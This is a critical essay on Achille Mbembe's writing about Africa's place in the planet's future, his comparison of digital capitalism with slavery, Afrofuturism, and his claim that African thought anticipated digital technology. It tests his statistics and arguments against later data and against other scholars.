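# Achille Mbembe on Africa, Afrofuturism and the future of technology

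## Why Mbembe says the planet's future will be decided in Africa

Achille Mbembe is a Cameroonian historian and political theorist at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. He writes about colonial rule and what came after it, about race, and increasingly about technology and the condition of the Earth. Kevin Okoth writes in the London Review of Books that Mbembe's admirers include Emmanuel Macron and the philosopher Judith Butler.

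Mbembe, born in 1957, began as a historian of political violence. His master's thesis at the University of Yaoundé was about the anticolonial insurrections of the 1950s in southern Cameroon, during which French troops killed his uncle. The university let him graduate but never examined the thesis. He took a doctorate at the Sorbonne, spent some years in the United States, directed the Council for the Development of Social Science Research in Africa in Dakar from 1996 to 2000, then moved to Johannesburg. *De la postcolonie* (2000), the book that made his name, describes how rulers and ruled in independent African states came to share a single political theatre. *Critique de la raison nègre* (2013) traces the idea of race to the Atlantic slave trade and describes a "becoming-black of the world", in which the treatment that slavers reserved for Africans spreads to other people. *Politiques de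 l'inimitié* (2016), published in English as *Necropolitics*, is about power exercised by deciding who may live and who must face death. *Brutalisme* (2020) examines what capitalism and computing do to bodies and to matter.

Mbembe's later work is organised around the word "planetary". In *How To Develop A Planetary Consciousness*, he told Gilman and Blake in 2022 that he used the word to tie life and its futures to the Earth, and he included animals, plants, minerals and human inventions in that living world. A planetary question therefore concerns everything that shares the Earth, not only the members of one state.

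The writer Taiye Selasi coined "Afropolitanism" in the mid-2000s for mobile, cosmopolitan people of African origin. Two years after her essay, Mbembe published four pages on the subject in an exhibition catalogue. He argues, according to poco.lit.'s *Afropolitanism as ethico-political stance*, that being African cannot depend on race, because people have always moved into, out of and across the continent, among them migrants from Asia, the Middle East and Europe. The word soon drew criticism from Emma Dabiri, for its "rapacious consumerism", and from Binyavanga Wainaina, for turning cultural mixture into a commodity. That criticism fits Selasi's well-travelled professionals better than it fits Mbembe's argument about centuries of migration. Still, as poco.lit. points out, his essay sets no terms for the commerce that comes with this mixing, and advertisers can use the word without its politics.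 In Johannesburg, the city he took as his model, African migrants often face xenophobic violence. Okoth reads Afropolitanism as a response to that kind of failure, which makes it more an ideal than a description.

### The thesis and its opponents

In *Africa In The New Century* (2016), Mbembe argues that the destiny of the planet "will be played out, to a large extent, in Africa", the one idea he wants his audience to remember. He offers it against two earlier verdicts on the continent, with which he begins. G. W. F. Hegel, in lectures published in 1837, called Africa "no historical part of the World", a place without movement or development. The American journalist Robert Kaplan, in "The Coming Anarchy" (*The Atlantic*, February 1994), described a West Africa of disease, overpopulation, crime, private armies and crumbling borders, and warned that most of the world would eventually go the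 same way.

When Mbembe says the planet's future will be decided in Africa, he is making at least three claims, and he does not distinguish between them. He is claiming that Africa holds much of what the planet's future depends on, that what happens elsewhere can be seen earlier in Africa, and that Africa's future is unusually open. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and he has much more for some than for others.

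Mbembe's argument about Africa's holdings rests largely on figures. He expects more than two billion Africans by 2050, and he gives the continent 10% of the world's oil reserves, 40% of its gold and 80 to 90% of its chromium and platinum-group metals. Africa also has farmland, a large potential for renewable energy and the world's second-largest mass of tropical forest, which stores enough carbon to matter to everyone. He notes that African forest cover shrank by 10% between 1990 and 2005. These holdings are part of what he means when he calls Africa the "last frontier of capitalism". In BUALA's *Africa is the last frontier of capitalism*, a 2018 interview, he explains that the continent contains the last reserves of almost everything capitalism will need, including people, and that the logic of endless exploitation has not yet taken it over completely. He also used the phrase more optimistically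 in the 2016 essay, where he points to growth of 4.9% a year from 2000 to 2008 and to foreign direct investment that rose from $9 billion to $62 billion over the same years.

Even if the planet's future is decided in Africa, Africans may have little say in it, as Mbembe's own evidence on money suggests. He cites a 2013 African Development Bank report, which estimated that African economies lost between $597 billion and $1.4 trillion in net resource transfers from 1980 to 2009. That is an average of roughly $20 billion to $47 billion a year, and even the lower figure is about twice the foreign investment he reports for 2000. The range is wide, as one would expect when some of the money leaves illicitly. Asked in the BUALA interview why Africa never managed to keep its best resources and people, Mbembe called it the continent's great enigma and did not claim to have solved it.

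### Does Africa go first?

Mbembe supports his claim about timing mainly with structural adjustment, the programmes through which the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank tied loans to spending cuts, privatisation and freer markets. He argues that in the mid-1980s these programmes made Africa a laboratory for policies that governments later applied in parts of Europe, such as Greece. He says the policies called for governments to enforce market relations wherever they could and to replace public provision with private purchase. Any redistribution was to go upwards, on the theory that the rich work harder when their taxes fall and the poor work harder when their wages and benefits fall. He says companies also tried out business practices around African mines and oilfields, including offshoring, private security contracting and new methods of tax avoidance, and he thinks these helped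 to remake the corporation worldwide.

Mbembe has the order of events right, since African governments were cutting budgets under supervision some twenty-five years before the Greek one did. But "laboratory" also implies that somebody carried the results from Africa to Greece, and Mbembe does not document that step. The IMF had a hand in both cases, so a shared doctrine would explain the likeness equally well. Latin American countries also went through comparable programmes in the same period as Africa, and Chile had made its market reforms in the 1970s. The comparison still supports a weaker but useful point. Anyone who had lived through adjustment in Zambia would have recognised a good deal in Athens after 2010, and European commentators who treated Greek austerity as unprecedented had overlooked Africa's experience.

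The anthropologists Jean and John Comaroff make a stronger claim in *Theory from the South* (2012), that Europe and North America are evolving towards Africa. Marx had written that the advanced country shows the backward one its future, and Gilman and Blake suggested to Mbembe that this had been reversed. He replied that he would not endorse the Comaroffs' argument wholesale, and preferred to say that risks once thought peculiar to certain classes or races now reach many more people. His caution is consistent with his rejection of a single path of development, because the claim that the world follows Africa still assumes such a path and only changes who is ahead on it.

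### How open is the future?

The claim about openness has the least support. Mbembe writes that ideas of time built on linear progress are giving way to open-ended ones, and that many people on the continent believe self-organisation and small ruptures can produce "tipping points". He describes cities such as Lagos and Kinshasa, which have grown since the 1980s in a decentralised, almost random way, and an art scene that no longer fits European categories. These examples are suggestive, but he offers no survey of what Africans expect and no case where small ruptures led to a tipping point. In March 2019 he told the anthropologist Irena Šumi, in *Povsem lahko se zgodi, da se bo prihodnost planeta odigrala v Afriki* (roughly, "it may well be that the planet's future will play out in Africa"), that the planetary reach of Africa's predicament was objective and concrete. But he himself called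 the idea that the planet's future would probably play out there more speculative, a matter of hope. He said that people smile politely when they hear it and think you are mad.

Openness also has a bleak side. In SenePlus' *L'Afrique, laboratoire vivant où s'esquissent les figures du monde à venir*, Mbembe says that nearly everything in Africa tends to be temporary and that most effort is wasted on adapting and surviving. It is not always clear whether he means that the future is open because people have many options or because nothing lasts long enough to plan around.

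### The figures on phones and the internet

Mobile technology is one of the few subjects on which Mbembe gave figures to support his optimism, and enough time has passed to check them. In the 2016 essay he wrote that only 20% of the continent's one billion people were online, though the share was rising fast, and that more than 720 million Africans had mobile phones. He also repeated a McKinsey forecast that the internet could contribute about $300 billion to Africa's GDP by 2025 if its impact matched that of mobile phones.

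Internet use has grown. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, put it at 36% of Africa's population in *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025). That is still by far the lowest share of any ITU region; the next lowest was the Arab States, at 70%. The ITU counts Egypt, Morocco and their neighbours among the Arab States, so the share for the whole continent must be somewhat higher.

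The answer also depends on what counts as use. The ITU counts anyone who has gone online from any device, anywhere, in the past three months, according to Our World in Data's *Share of individuals using the internet* (2026). GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, counts only people who use mobile internet on their own device. By that measure, 28% of Africans are users, although mobile broadband reaches 92% of the population, as allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026) reports. The remaining 64% live within range of a network but do not use it. GSMA's *Sub-Saharan Africa* gives a slightly lower percentage for this group and puts it at almost a billion people. Mbembe's figures implied that about 800 million Africans were offline. The definitions differ too much to subtract one number from the other, but population growth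 has evidently kept the number of people offline very large even as their share has fallen.

Small changes from one year to the next mean little, because the ITU revises its past estimates when new data come in. ITU (2026) did this in November with its world total for 2025. BusinessDay reported an ITU figure of 38% for Africa in 2024, which is higher than the agency's later figure for 2025, but the share of Africans online did not fall between those years.

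The figure of 720 million phone owners is more doubtful, because it probably counts SIM cards, and many people have two or more. According to GSMA's *The Mobile Economy Sub-Saharan Africa 2022 Infographic* (2022), sub-Saharan Africa had 917 million SIM connections in 2021 but only 515 million subscribers, or about 1.8 cards each. At that rate, 720 million cards would belong to about 400 million people.

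The nearest available comparison for McKinsey's $300 billion internet forecast is in GSMA's *Mobile technologies contributed $240 billion to Africa's economy in 2025*. The $240 billion, 7.8% of GDP, covers all mobile technologies and services, and GSMA does not expect it to pass $290 billion before 2030. This suggests that McKinsey's forecast was probably too high, but we can't be sure because it was not limited to mobile connections and the two organisations may define a contribution to GDP differently.

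The data can show whether access grew and roughly whether one forecast held, but not whether African digital life foreshadows digital life elsewhere, or who owns the networks and keeps the profits. Continental averages also hide the gap between cities and the countryside. City dwellers in Africa are 2.6 times as likely as rural people to be online, compared with 1.1 times in Europe, according to ITU's *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025). African finance ministries can change one part of the continent's future, the price of a phone, because they tax devices. Duties on devices made up $20 billion of the $45 billion that the mobile sector paid in taxes across Africa in 2025, according to GSMA's *The Mobile Economy Africa 2026* (2026), though GSMA wants those duties cut and so has reason to stress them.

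### Kaplan's Africa, Mbembe's Africa

Mbembe and Kaplan both ask the rest of the world to look at Africa to see what is coming, but they disagree about the causes. Kaplan attributes West Africa's trouble mostly to local population pressure, disease and crime, and presents it as a threat to other countries, which will lead his readers to think about borders. Mbembe includes lenders, mining companies and offshore finance among the causes, so his readers will think about creditors instead. In his account, part of what now spreads from Africa is what outsiders first did there.

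Kaplan and Mbembe also disagree about whether population growth determines Africa's future. Kaplan, invoking Thomas Malthus, thought it did, while Mbembe treats a young population as a resource and regards the outcome as undecided. The record up to 2016 favoured Mbembe. Real income per person had risen by more than 30% in ten years, after shrinking by nearly 10% over the previous two decades, and malaria deaths had fallen by 30% in some of the worst-affected countries. But as a prediction, Mbembe's claim that the planet's future lies in Africa is too loose to test, unlike Kaplan's forecast, because a booming Africa and a ruined one would both support it. It works better as an argument about where historians and philosophers should look, and his remark to Šumi about hope suggests that he partly sees it that way himself.

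### Who gains from a laboratory?

In the SenePlus interview, Mbembe calls Africa a living laboratory in which the world to come is already taking shape. The word is less flattering than it sounds, because in most laboratories one party designs the experiment and another undergoes it. Under structural adjustment, the designers were in Washington. Okoth, drawing on the political scientist Jean-François Bayart, writes that African governments had kept the peace by sharing out spoils, and that when austerity left them with less to share, they lost their one real source of legitimacy while poverty and inequality soared. The people who went through the experiment saw little benefit from whatever anyone learned. Okoth also quotes the economist Peter Lawrence, who observed in 2023 that rising debt and slow growth had brought the programmes back.

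Mbembe describes Africa as a continent in acceleration, but he also asks what it is accelerating towards, at what cost, and who will pay. He sees a "mostly extractive" capitalism of scattered enclaves, especially mines, in which firms profit from a place while avoiding their legal and environmental obligations to it. He is ambivalent about Chinese investment. State-run companies often bring their own workers, and the gains for local employment are uncertain, but cheap motorcycles, solar chargers and easily repaired tractors suit small African businesses well.

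Mbembe's argument is weakest on what would change this. He calls for people to share the Earth again, among themselves and with other species, and he told Gilman and Blake that everyone should have a right to move across it. Okoth was "astonished" at how far the project relies on the goodwill of the West, when richer countries still extract African raw materials and Mbembe names no force that would make them stop. The objection seems right, and it matters most for the laboratory, because people who cannot refuse an experiment are in a weak position to bargain over its results. Mbembe comes closest to a strategy in the BUALA interview, where he advises Africa to manage its antagonism with China cleverly, so that it serves African interests in the long run. He added that, for the time being, China was coming in, extracting what it wanted and leaving.

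## Afrofuturism and the history of people treated as things

Mbembe bases much of his account of digital life on the slave trade, in which foreign traders took people out of Africa long before foreign companies took its metals. He shares this starting point with Afrofuturism, a body of music, fiction, film and visual art in which Black artists use science fiction and technology to think about their own history.

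The American critic Mark Dery named Afrofuturism in "Black to the Future", his early-1990s interviews with the novelist Samuel Delany and the critics Greg Tate and Tricia Rose. Dery wondered why so few African Americans wrote science fiction, given that their ancestors had lived through one of its standard plots, in which strangers abduct people to an alien country. He applied the word to fiction about African-American concerns in a technological age, and more widely to African-American art that borrows images of machines and of "a prosthetically enhanced future". He also asked whether people could imagine a future at all after others had deliberately erased their past. Africa hardly figures in this definition, except as the place the captives came from.

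Afrofuturist art is older than the term "Afrofuturism". Sun Ra, a jazz bandleader born Herman Blount in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1914, said that he came from Saturn, and he dressed his band, the Arkestra, in costumes that drew on ancient Egypt and outer space. In the film *Space Is the Place* (1974), he lands in Oakland, California, planning to resettle Black people on another planet. He tells a group of teenagers that he is not real and neither are they, because if they existed in American society they would not have to seek equal rights. Sun Ra was joking, but people whom the law once listed as property had some reason to doubt that the word "human" was meant to include them.

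Mbembe takes that doubt seriously. In *Politiques de l'inimitié* he attributes to Afrofuturists the view that Black experience defeats the idea of a human species, since slavery forced some humans to share the fate of tools. His own version is more historical. In *The Reason of Unreason*, Mbembe and Goldberg discuss the rule that a person is not a thing, on which modern ideas of emancipation depend. Mbembe says that capitalism disregards this rule. European philosophers were writing about universal man while merchants from the same countries bought and sold people. On this view slavery was consistent with humanism, because the humanists' idea of "man" had excluded some humans from the start.

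In *Critique of Black Reason*, Mbembe (2017) says that the constitution Haiti's revolutionaries wrote after defeating France took racial equality and universal liberty to their ultimate conclusion. That was a humanist achievement by people whom most humanists had ignored. Mbembe's evidence counts against Europe's claim to have put humanism into practice more than against humanism itself, and he ends the book by asking for a better humanism.

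### From merchandise to data

Mbembe presents the becoming-black of the world in the introduction to that book. His French word is *nègre*, an insult tied to the history of slavery, and "black" is a mild translation. Tranchant (2024), in *Faire de l'histoire de la philosophie*, explains that Mbembe uses it for a historical condition that follows when brutality becomes universal. The thesis is therefore about how people are treated, whatever their skin colour.

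Mbembe (2013), in *Critique de la raison nègre*, does not set the argument out in steps, but it can be reconstructed like this:

Premise 1: From the fifteenth to the nineteenth century, the Atlantic slave trade turned African men and women into objects, merchandise and money.

Premise 2: Digital capitalism turns people into data and code, and presses them to put themselves on the market.

Premise 3: Capital can now do without much human labour, so many people are no longer even worth exploiting.

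Premise 4: To have a price, and to be disposable, is what made up the condition of the enslaved.

Conclusion: A condition once reserved for Africans is spreading to other people.

Mbembe himself states the claims about slavery, data and labour, but he only implies the claim about what the condition of enslaved people consisted of. Most of the disagreement depends on that implied claim.

Mbembe's account of slavery is well supported. He dates the first public sale of Black captives in Portugal to 1444, and he distinguishes the Atlantic trade from older African forms of servitude because it used race to serve capital. Captives were plainly merchandise, but the term "money" needs more explanation. Mbembe cites Ian Baucom's *Specters of the Atlantic* (2005), a study of the slave ship *Zong*. In 1781 its crew threw more than 130 captives into the sea, and the owners claimed £30 for each from their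 insurers. Such a claim makes sense only if a person is a sum of money that the owner can recover after the person's death.

Mbembe calls the present neoliberal, by which he means a phase of history dominated by the silicon industries and digital technology, in which every event in life can acquire a market value. Most writers use the word for privatisation and free markets. The typical person of this phase is an "entrepreneur of himself", who rebuilds his private life in public and offers it for sale. Mbembe calls this figure a human-thing, human-machine, human-code and human-flux. He adds that there are no longer workers as such, only "nomads" of labour. In his view, the tragedy was once that capital exploited people, and it is now that the multitude can no longer be exploited at all. He gives no employment figures for this, and it is plainly too strong as a claim about everyone who works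 for a living.

Besides data and redundancy, Mbembe lists other things he thinks are spreading: wars of occupation, militarised borders, mass imprisonment and a new class of people in Europe who can never pay off their debts. In the London Review of Books, Okoth finds the same warning in Mbembe's writing on necropolitics, where the condition of the colonies is becoming that of all "subaltern" humanity, meaning people with little power anywhere. This part of the argument has little to do with computers, and a refugee in a detention camp is a better example of it than someone with a social media account.

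Mbembe also says in the introduction that capitalism is merging with animism, the treatment of objects as if they were alive. The anthropologists Newell and Pype (2021), in *Decolonizing the Virtual*, quote him as saying that the two have "finally merged", but the French describes a tendency, and he goes on to call the fusion "potential". Olla, in *Metamorphic Humanity*, gives everyday examples of things becoming more like persons and persons more like things. Engineers give devices voices, faces and genders, corporations claim legal rights that used to belong to human beings, and people learn to value themselves by ratings and scores.

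These movements could happen separately, since talking to a phone with a friendly voice doesn't turn anyone into an object. Mbembe connects them through the image. He writes that capital now circulates "from image to image" and that images speed up desire. People who want to be seen must turn themselves into images too, and then they compete in the same market as goods. This describes an influencer's work reasonably well, but it is less convincing for a warehouse worker, who also generates data all day without offering an image of herself for sale.

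### A cotton picker and a courier

One way to test the thesis is to compare an enslaved woman picking cotton in Mississippi in the 1850s with a courier delivering meals for an app today. In *Accounting for Slavery* (2018), the historian Caitlin Rosenthal describes printed account books in which planters entered the weight of cotton each person picked every day and, once a year, the change in that person's market value. The courier's company logs her speed, the orders she refuses and her customers' ratings, and it may use those numbers to offer her less work or close her account. In both cases somebody else chooses the measure, and the worker has little chance to dispute it and can be replaced.

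But the planter owned the picker. He could sell her, mortgage her, leave her to his children or have her whipped for a light basket, and by law any child of hers was his property too. The courier can log off, sue, join a union or look for another job. Rent and debt may keep her working, but no court will send her back. Bernal (2021), in *Digitality and Decolonization*, makes a related point about a television campaign that likened boys working on fishing boats in Ghana to slaves. She writes that their situation, however deplorable, was informal and illegal, whereas Western slavery was "an institution codified in law". This distinction applies even more strongly to the courier.

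"Turning people into data" also differs from turning them into merchandise. When a planter sold the picker, she had to go with the buyer and might never see her family again. A company that sells the courier's data sells only a copy, and she can still go home to her family, though the copy can hurt her if a lender or an employer relies on it. Slavery took away people's control over themselves, not just over information about them.

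The claim about superfluous people is harder to fit to slavery, because planters bought captives for their labour. Mbembe gave a partial answer when he told Goldberg that the body put to work was the same body that was "continually under attack or made redundant". In the sugar colonies of the Caribbean, planters did often work people to death and buy more. Any one captive was replaceable, even though the plantation could not run without captives. The courier is replaceable in that sense. The people Mbembe calls superfluous differ from both because nobody wants their labour at any price.

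Bernal suggests a closer comparison when she says that insecure "gig" work creates conditions "not unlike" those of informal economies in Africa. A minibus driver in Lagos who hires his vehicle by the day and bears all the risk of poor takings is in a similar position to the courier. This comparison keeps Mbembe's idea that Africans experienced certain conditions of work before many Europeans did, without using slavery to explain those conditions.

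### What was specific to racial slavery

Critics of the thesis object that it applies the word "black" so widely that it leaves out Black people. Marriott (2018), in *The becoming-black of the world?*, calls the result "blackness without blacks". He also thinks the passage on labour strangely implies that being exploited as a slave was a better fate than being a modern nomad in debt. This second criticism seems unfair, because in the French, Mbembe contrasts today's multitude with people whom capital once exploited as workers, and a page later with the alienated subject of early industrialisation. He is referring to factory labour there rather than slavery. But Marriott's reading is understandable, because Mbembe moves between the histories of industrial labour and slavery without much warning.

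Olla puts the main objection more simply when she asks whether some forms of racism are still aimed at Black people in particular. She thinks Mbembe should have engaged with African-American scholars such as Saidiya Hartman, who writes of an "afterlife of slavery" in the United States. Hartman's examples are early death, imprisonment, poverty, and limited access to health care and education, and these harms do not affect all smartphone users equally.

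Mbembe's texts contain several replies. He writes that the Black person is the only human in the modern order whose flesh became a thing and whose spirit became merchandise, "the living crypt of capital", so he does not treat the original case, that of Black people, as one among many. He also thinks racism continues. He describes a "racism without races" that uses culture and religion in place of biology and feeds hostility to Muslims, and he warns against believing that the world has left the regime of the slave trade behind.

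Mbembe is also more careful than his critics sometimes allow. Marriott quotes him as saying that the risks enslaved people ran have "now become the norm" for subaltern humanity, but Mbembe wrote, in French, "if not the norm, at least the lot". He is saying that the risks have spread to people without power, not that slavery has. Unfortunately, he drops this caution two pages later, when he defines the becoming-black of the world as a new norm of existence extended to the whole planet. In the conversation with Goldberg he calls it only a process that "could be universalized", and the modest version of his claim is the one worth defending.

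These replies deal with the charge that Mbembe forgets slavery, but they leave open Olla's question about the present. If a Black courier and a white courier who work for the same app are both now "black" in Mbembe's sense, he also needs to explain what racism adds for the Black courier, and he does not do so in the introduction.

In his conversation with Goldberg, Mbembe raises another difficulty, this time with his own premise. He says that the argument about turning human beings into things "has its limits". Wherever slave traders took them, captives went on making language, ritual and memory, and they never stopped wanting to be free. If so, slavery never turned persons into things, even though owners treated them as things in law and with great violence. I think this correction improves the thesis.

 

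On that reading, it is about what powerful people attempt, and it leaves room for how others respond. Olla reads it this way, as "an invitation constructed through hyperbole" to learn from those who survived the first attempt.

### How far is Mbembe an Afrofuturist?

In 2014 Mbembe paired the two ideas in the title of an essay for the journal *Politique africaine*, "Afrofuturisme et devenir-nègre du monde". Two years later he gave the lecture "Future Knowledges" to the African Studies Association in Washington. Newell and Pype see the lecture as a step towards "an academic Afrofuturism", because he wanted scholars to use older African knowledge as a guide to digital life. The label partly fits, but Dery's artists used images of technology to recover a past that slavery had destroyed, while Mbembe draws on the past to understand technology.

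Bernal finds an Afrofuturist element at the end of the lecture too, and it worries her. Mbembe closed by calling Africa the only place on Earth where people can still "begin anew", and he pointed to its land and minerals. She compares this with Wakanda, the African kingdom in the film *Black Panther* (2018), which no empire ever colonised and which owes its advanced technology to a rare metal, vibranium. The real counterpart is coltan, an ore that manufacturers need for mobile phones. Much of it comes from African mines, and the wealth has gone to Silicon Valley and other centres in richer countries. Bernal thinks Afrofuturism helps people imagine more than life after colonialism, but she argues that having the metal is not enough, since Wakanda also controls its mines and keeps what they earn. Mbembe has written at length about extraction from Africa, which makes the lecture's hopeful ending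 harder to explain.

The Nigerian-American novelist Nnedi Okorafor has a different complaint about Afrofuturism. She prefers "Africanfuturism", which she defined in 2019 as rooted first in African culture, history and mythology, with no special place for the West. In her example, Wakanda builds its first outpost in Oakland in an Afrofuturist story, and in a neighbouring African country in an Africanfuturist one. Mbembe also looks to Africa for material. He told Goldberg that he wanted to read African-American thought "from the other side of the Atlantic", and he gives a chapter of the 2013 book to the Nigerian novelist Amos Tutuola. In Tutuola's *The Palm-Wine Drinkard* (1952), a handsome stranger turns out to have rented most of his body, and he pays for each part as he gives it back. For Mbembe, Tutuola's patched and extended character is "the human subject to come" rather than a "Black"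 subject. Unlike Okorafor, who wants fiction with firm African roots, Mbembe wants to start from Africa and arrive at an idea of humanity as a whole.

Joseph Tonda, a sociologist who works in Gabon, is much less hopeful. He calls his idea "Afrodystopia", and the subtitle of his 2021 book on it translates as "life in the dream of the Other". Newell and Pype summarise his earlier argument that money and screens dazzle people in central Africa and elsewhere, spreading images of wealth that stir up desire and make it hard to see clearly. Tonda compares the rapper Nicki Minaj in her videos to Mami Wata, a water spirit who seduces those who meet her. Tonda and Mbembe largely agree on the power of images. But Tonda's argument raises the question of whether an African dream of the technological future is African at all or was first imagined in California, and Mbembe's lecture offers no good answer.

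*Brutalisme* brings Mbembe somewhat closer to the artists. According to Ekotto, in *A Dream of Another World*, he treats Afrofuturism there alongside Afropessimism and Afropolitanism, as ideas from Africa and its diaspora that raise questions about life on Earth in general. He finds in recent art from the diaspora an attempt to reach beyond what can be observed, with Africa as the place of a new start and technology as almost mystical. Ekotto complains that the book does not engage deeply with African cultural production. She names people he might have discussed, among them the novelist Akwaeke Emezi, the photographer Leonard Pongo and the Kenyan artist Wangechi Mutu, whose collages join women's bodies to animals and machine parts. Her complaint is fair, and the omission is odd because Mbembe expects so much from African art. He shares Afrofuturism's questions about humans and objects, but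 he mostly leaves it to others to imagine futures.

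## The claim that African thought anticipated digital technology

Mbembe says that Africa was "digital before the digital", meaning that Africans had long thought about persons, objects and exchange in ways that digital technology has since made ordinary. Tutuola's stranger, who rents his body parts from other people, comes close to the kind of person Mbembe has in mind.

Mbembe claimed several times between 2015 and 2017 that African thought anticipated digital technology. *The Internet is Afropolitan*, a 2015 interview with the Dutch documentary maker van der Haak, discusses what phones and the internet are doing to African life. When van der Haak asked whether the digital world was then an African world, Mbembe answered "Absolutely". In the last part of "Future Knowledges", his 2016 Abiola lecture, he used the term "Afro-computation" for the spread of phones and digital media across the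 continent, which he called a silent revolution. A month later he reused much of the wording in *The digital age erases the divide between humans and objects* (2017), an essay for the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian. *Afrocomputation* (Mbembe and van der Haak, 2017) repeats the thesis for French readers.

### Lions, gods and spare parts

Mbembe's argument starts from metamorphosis. He told van der Haak that in African cosmologies a person could become a lion, and then a horse or a tree. Objects could change too. He writes in the essay that Africans saw them as "flexible living beings" with energy and sometimes occult powers, and that people and tools acted on each other. He says early anthropologists mistook this for animism. He does not explain what they got wrong, and later in the essay he compares today's fusion of people and devices to "a return to animism". He seems to accept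 the word as a description but to object to its use as a judgment that people had primitive minds.

Mbembe writes that people in the old African world were never satisfied with being only human, and added to themselves the attributes of animals, plants and objects. He describes being a person as a matter of "composition", which involved constantly dealing with other forces to capture some of their power. The Cameroonian anthropologist Francis Nyamnjoh has applied a similar idea to phones and computers. Newell and Pype quote him defining juju, a West African word for magic, as "a technology of self-activation and self-extension".

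In Mbembe's account, societies grew much as persons did. He says that no ethnic group in Africa can seriously claim never to have moved, and that migrating groups absorbed the people they met. The winners of a war adopted the losers' gods and took their women as wives, which made the conquered relatives. He calls this amalgamation, a term that understates what happened to the women.

Mbembe's two examples of African openness to new things are not very strong. Senegalese Islam does differ from Islam in Saudi Arabia or Iran, but so does Indonesian Islam, and religions that spread far usually change. He also said you could pay in dollars, rand, pounds or yen in Zimbabwe. That was true in 2015, but Zimbabweans were using foreign money because hyperinflation had destroyed their own. He would have done better to develop his preceding remark that West Africans used many currencies side by side for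 centuries.

The essay also cites the habit of repair in African cities, where people take apart what others would throw away, then weld and recombine the pieces into something useful. Mbembe traces this habit to hardship. He says ancient Africans prized the ability to rework whatever they had because their future was volatile and catastrophes were common, and that brutal circumstances demand the same ability today.

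Digital technology also works by conversion, circulation and extension. A phone turns a voice, a photograph or a payment into code, sends it anywhere, and stores things its owner would otherwise have to remember. In the lecture, Mbembe called the smartphone a *grenier*, a storehouse.

Mbembe uses "digital" loosely. Engineers use the word for information that a machine handles as separate symbols, usually zeros and ones. The American scholar Ron Eglash looked for something closer to this in *African Fractals* (1999), where he described West African diviners who build their figures from single and double marks, a two-valued code. Mbembe compares styles of thought, and the comparison fits some cases better than others. His account of persons fits the idea of the phone as an extension of the self, but conversion is harder to match to digital technology. A man who turns into a lion temporarily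 stops being a man, whereas a woman who sends a photograph to a friend still has it on her phone. Copying is a large part of what makes digital media cheap and quick, and Mbembe's account of metamorphosis has no equivalent.

### A likeness is not yet a cause

Mbembe also thinks the likeness explains why Africans took to the technology. In the interview he said that the internet's "cultural success can be explained" by how deeply it meets the way Africans have always dealt with the world. In the essay he attributes the hold of new media on "the contemporary African mind" to both the culture of invention and repair and the affinity between digital technology and old ideas about matter and being. But even if the likeness is exact, it may not be the reason Africans took to the technology.

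Access and price offer a strong rival explanation for the spread of mobile phones. Most African households never had a landline, so a mobile was the first telephone they could get. It needed no cable to the house, basic handsets became cheaper, and people could buy airtime in small amounts. Mbembe recognises this, saying that the internet helps Africa to "leapfrog" stages that other continents went through. When van der Haak asked about the countryside, Mbembe didn't mention metamorphosis, but said that most villages in southern Cameroon now had electricity, and that television, the internet and mobile phones came with it.

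Cost can also help explain why so many Africans within range of mobile broadband do not use it. The people who stay offline have the same ancestors as those who go online, so an old affinity with the digital cannot explain the difference between them.

To support the causal claim, someone would have to compare communities that have similar networks, prices and incomes but differ in the ideas Mbembe describes. Cameroon might be a good place to do this. *Dazzled by New Media* (Geschiere 2021) contrasts the forest societies of West Central Africa, where ambitious people combined knowledge from many sources, with the Bamileke chieftaincies of western Cameroon, where a small elite guarded it. If Mbembe is right, people from the forest should have taken up phones sooner than equally well-off Bamileke, or used them more inventively. A comparison with poor regions of Asia that also had few landlines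 would help too. If phones spread just as fast there, African cosmology would explain little about how fast they spread in Africa. Mbembe makes neither comparison. His idea may be more useful for studying what people do with their phones than for explaining why they bought them.

### One Africa or many

Mbembe relies on the anthropologist Jane Guyer for the view that older African knowledge was open and not confined to a small group of experts. Geschiere, an anthropologist who has worked in eastern Cameroon since 1971, objects that Guyer's main examples come from the forest, and that among the Bamileke, secret knowledge still upholds a strict hierarchy around the chiefs.

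He also does not think that the open kind of knowledge is unique to Africa. Followers of cargo cults in Melanesia expect their ancestors to send them Western goods, and some now place those ancestors in Japan. Shamans have returned in Mongolia with their own mixtures of old and new. Geschiere worries about "culturalism", treating a culture as given and outside history, because it can feed identity politics that Mbembe would not want.

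Newell and Pype object to the word "precolonial" because it suggests a single, untouched Africa before contact with outsiders and hides the centuries of exchange that shaped what people now call tradition. They add that the word works against Mbembe's intentions, and they are right, since his stories of migration and captured gods describe the opposite of an isolated culture. His evidence is also a problem because, as they note, he finds these traditions in the colonial archive. His knowledge of the old African world therefore depends partly on the sort of observer he accuses of misunderstanding it.

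Mbembe anticipated some of this criticism. He told van der Haak that he was speaking in "rather essentialist terms", as if Africans shared one fixed nature, but he continued in the same terms, so the admission doesn't help much. Geschiere finds a better reply in the lecture, where Mbembe connects African openness with the continent's position at the edge of capitalism. A disposition that grew out of history could be absent among the Bamileke and present in Melanesia without contradicting his argument. But it would be much less distinctively African, and Mbembe would have to give up his claim that the internet directly reaches an "archaic unconscious", a phrase that also makes Bernal uncomfortable. He would also have to drop his remark that people can now pass almost directly from the Stone Age to the Digital Age, which is uncomfortably close to Hegel and leaves out the radio and the cybercafé.

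### Accra, Abidjan, Kinshasa

Fieldwork gives some parts of the argument more support than Mbembe does. In a 2017 chapter summarised by Newell and Pype, Ron Eglash and Ellen Foster studied makerspaces (shared workshops where people build and adapt technology), mainly in Ghana. They found that fixing and making are more closely linked in Africa than in the United States or Europe. They also compared the makerspaces with older collectives of blacksmiths and potters, who also worked from the bottom up and kept control of what they produced. Their informants, many of them IT engineers, rejected the idea that a "maker movement" was arriving from abroad to change Ghana. This is good evidence for the part of the argument about repair, because it links a present practice to particular crafts rather than to an unconscious. The makerspaces resemble the older collectives less when the makers start to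 sell. Newell and Pype observe that many African IT experts hope to become millionaires like Mark Zuckerberg, and that makerspaces often get help from foreign institutions.

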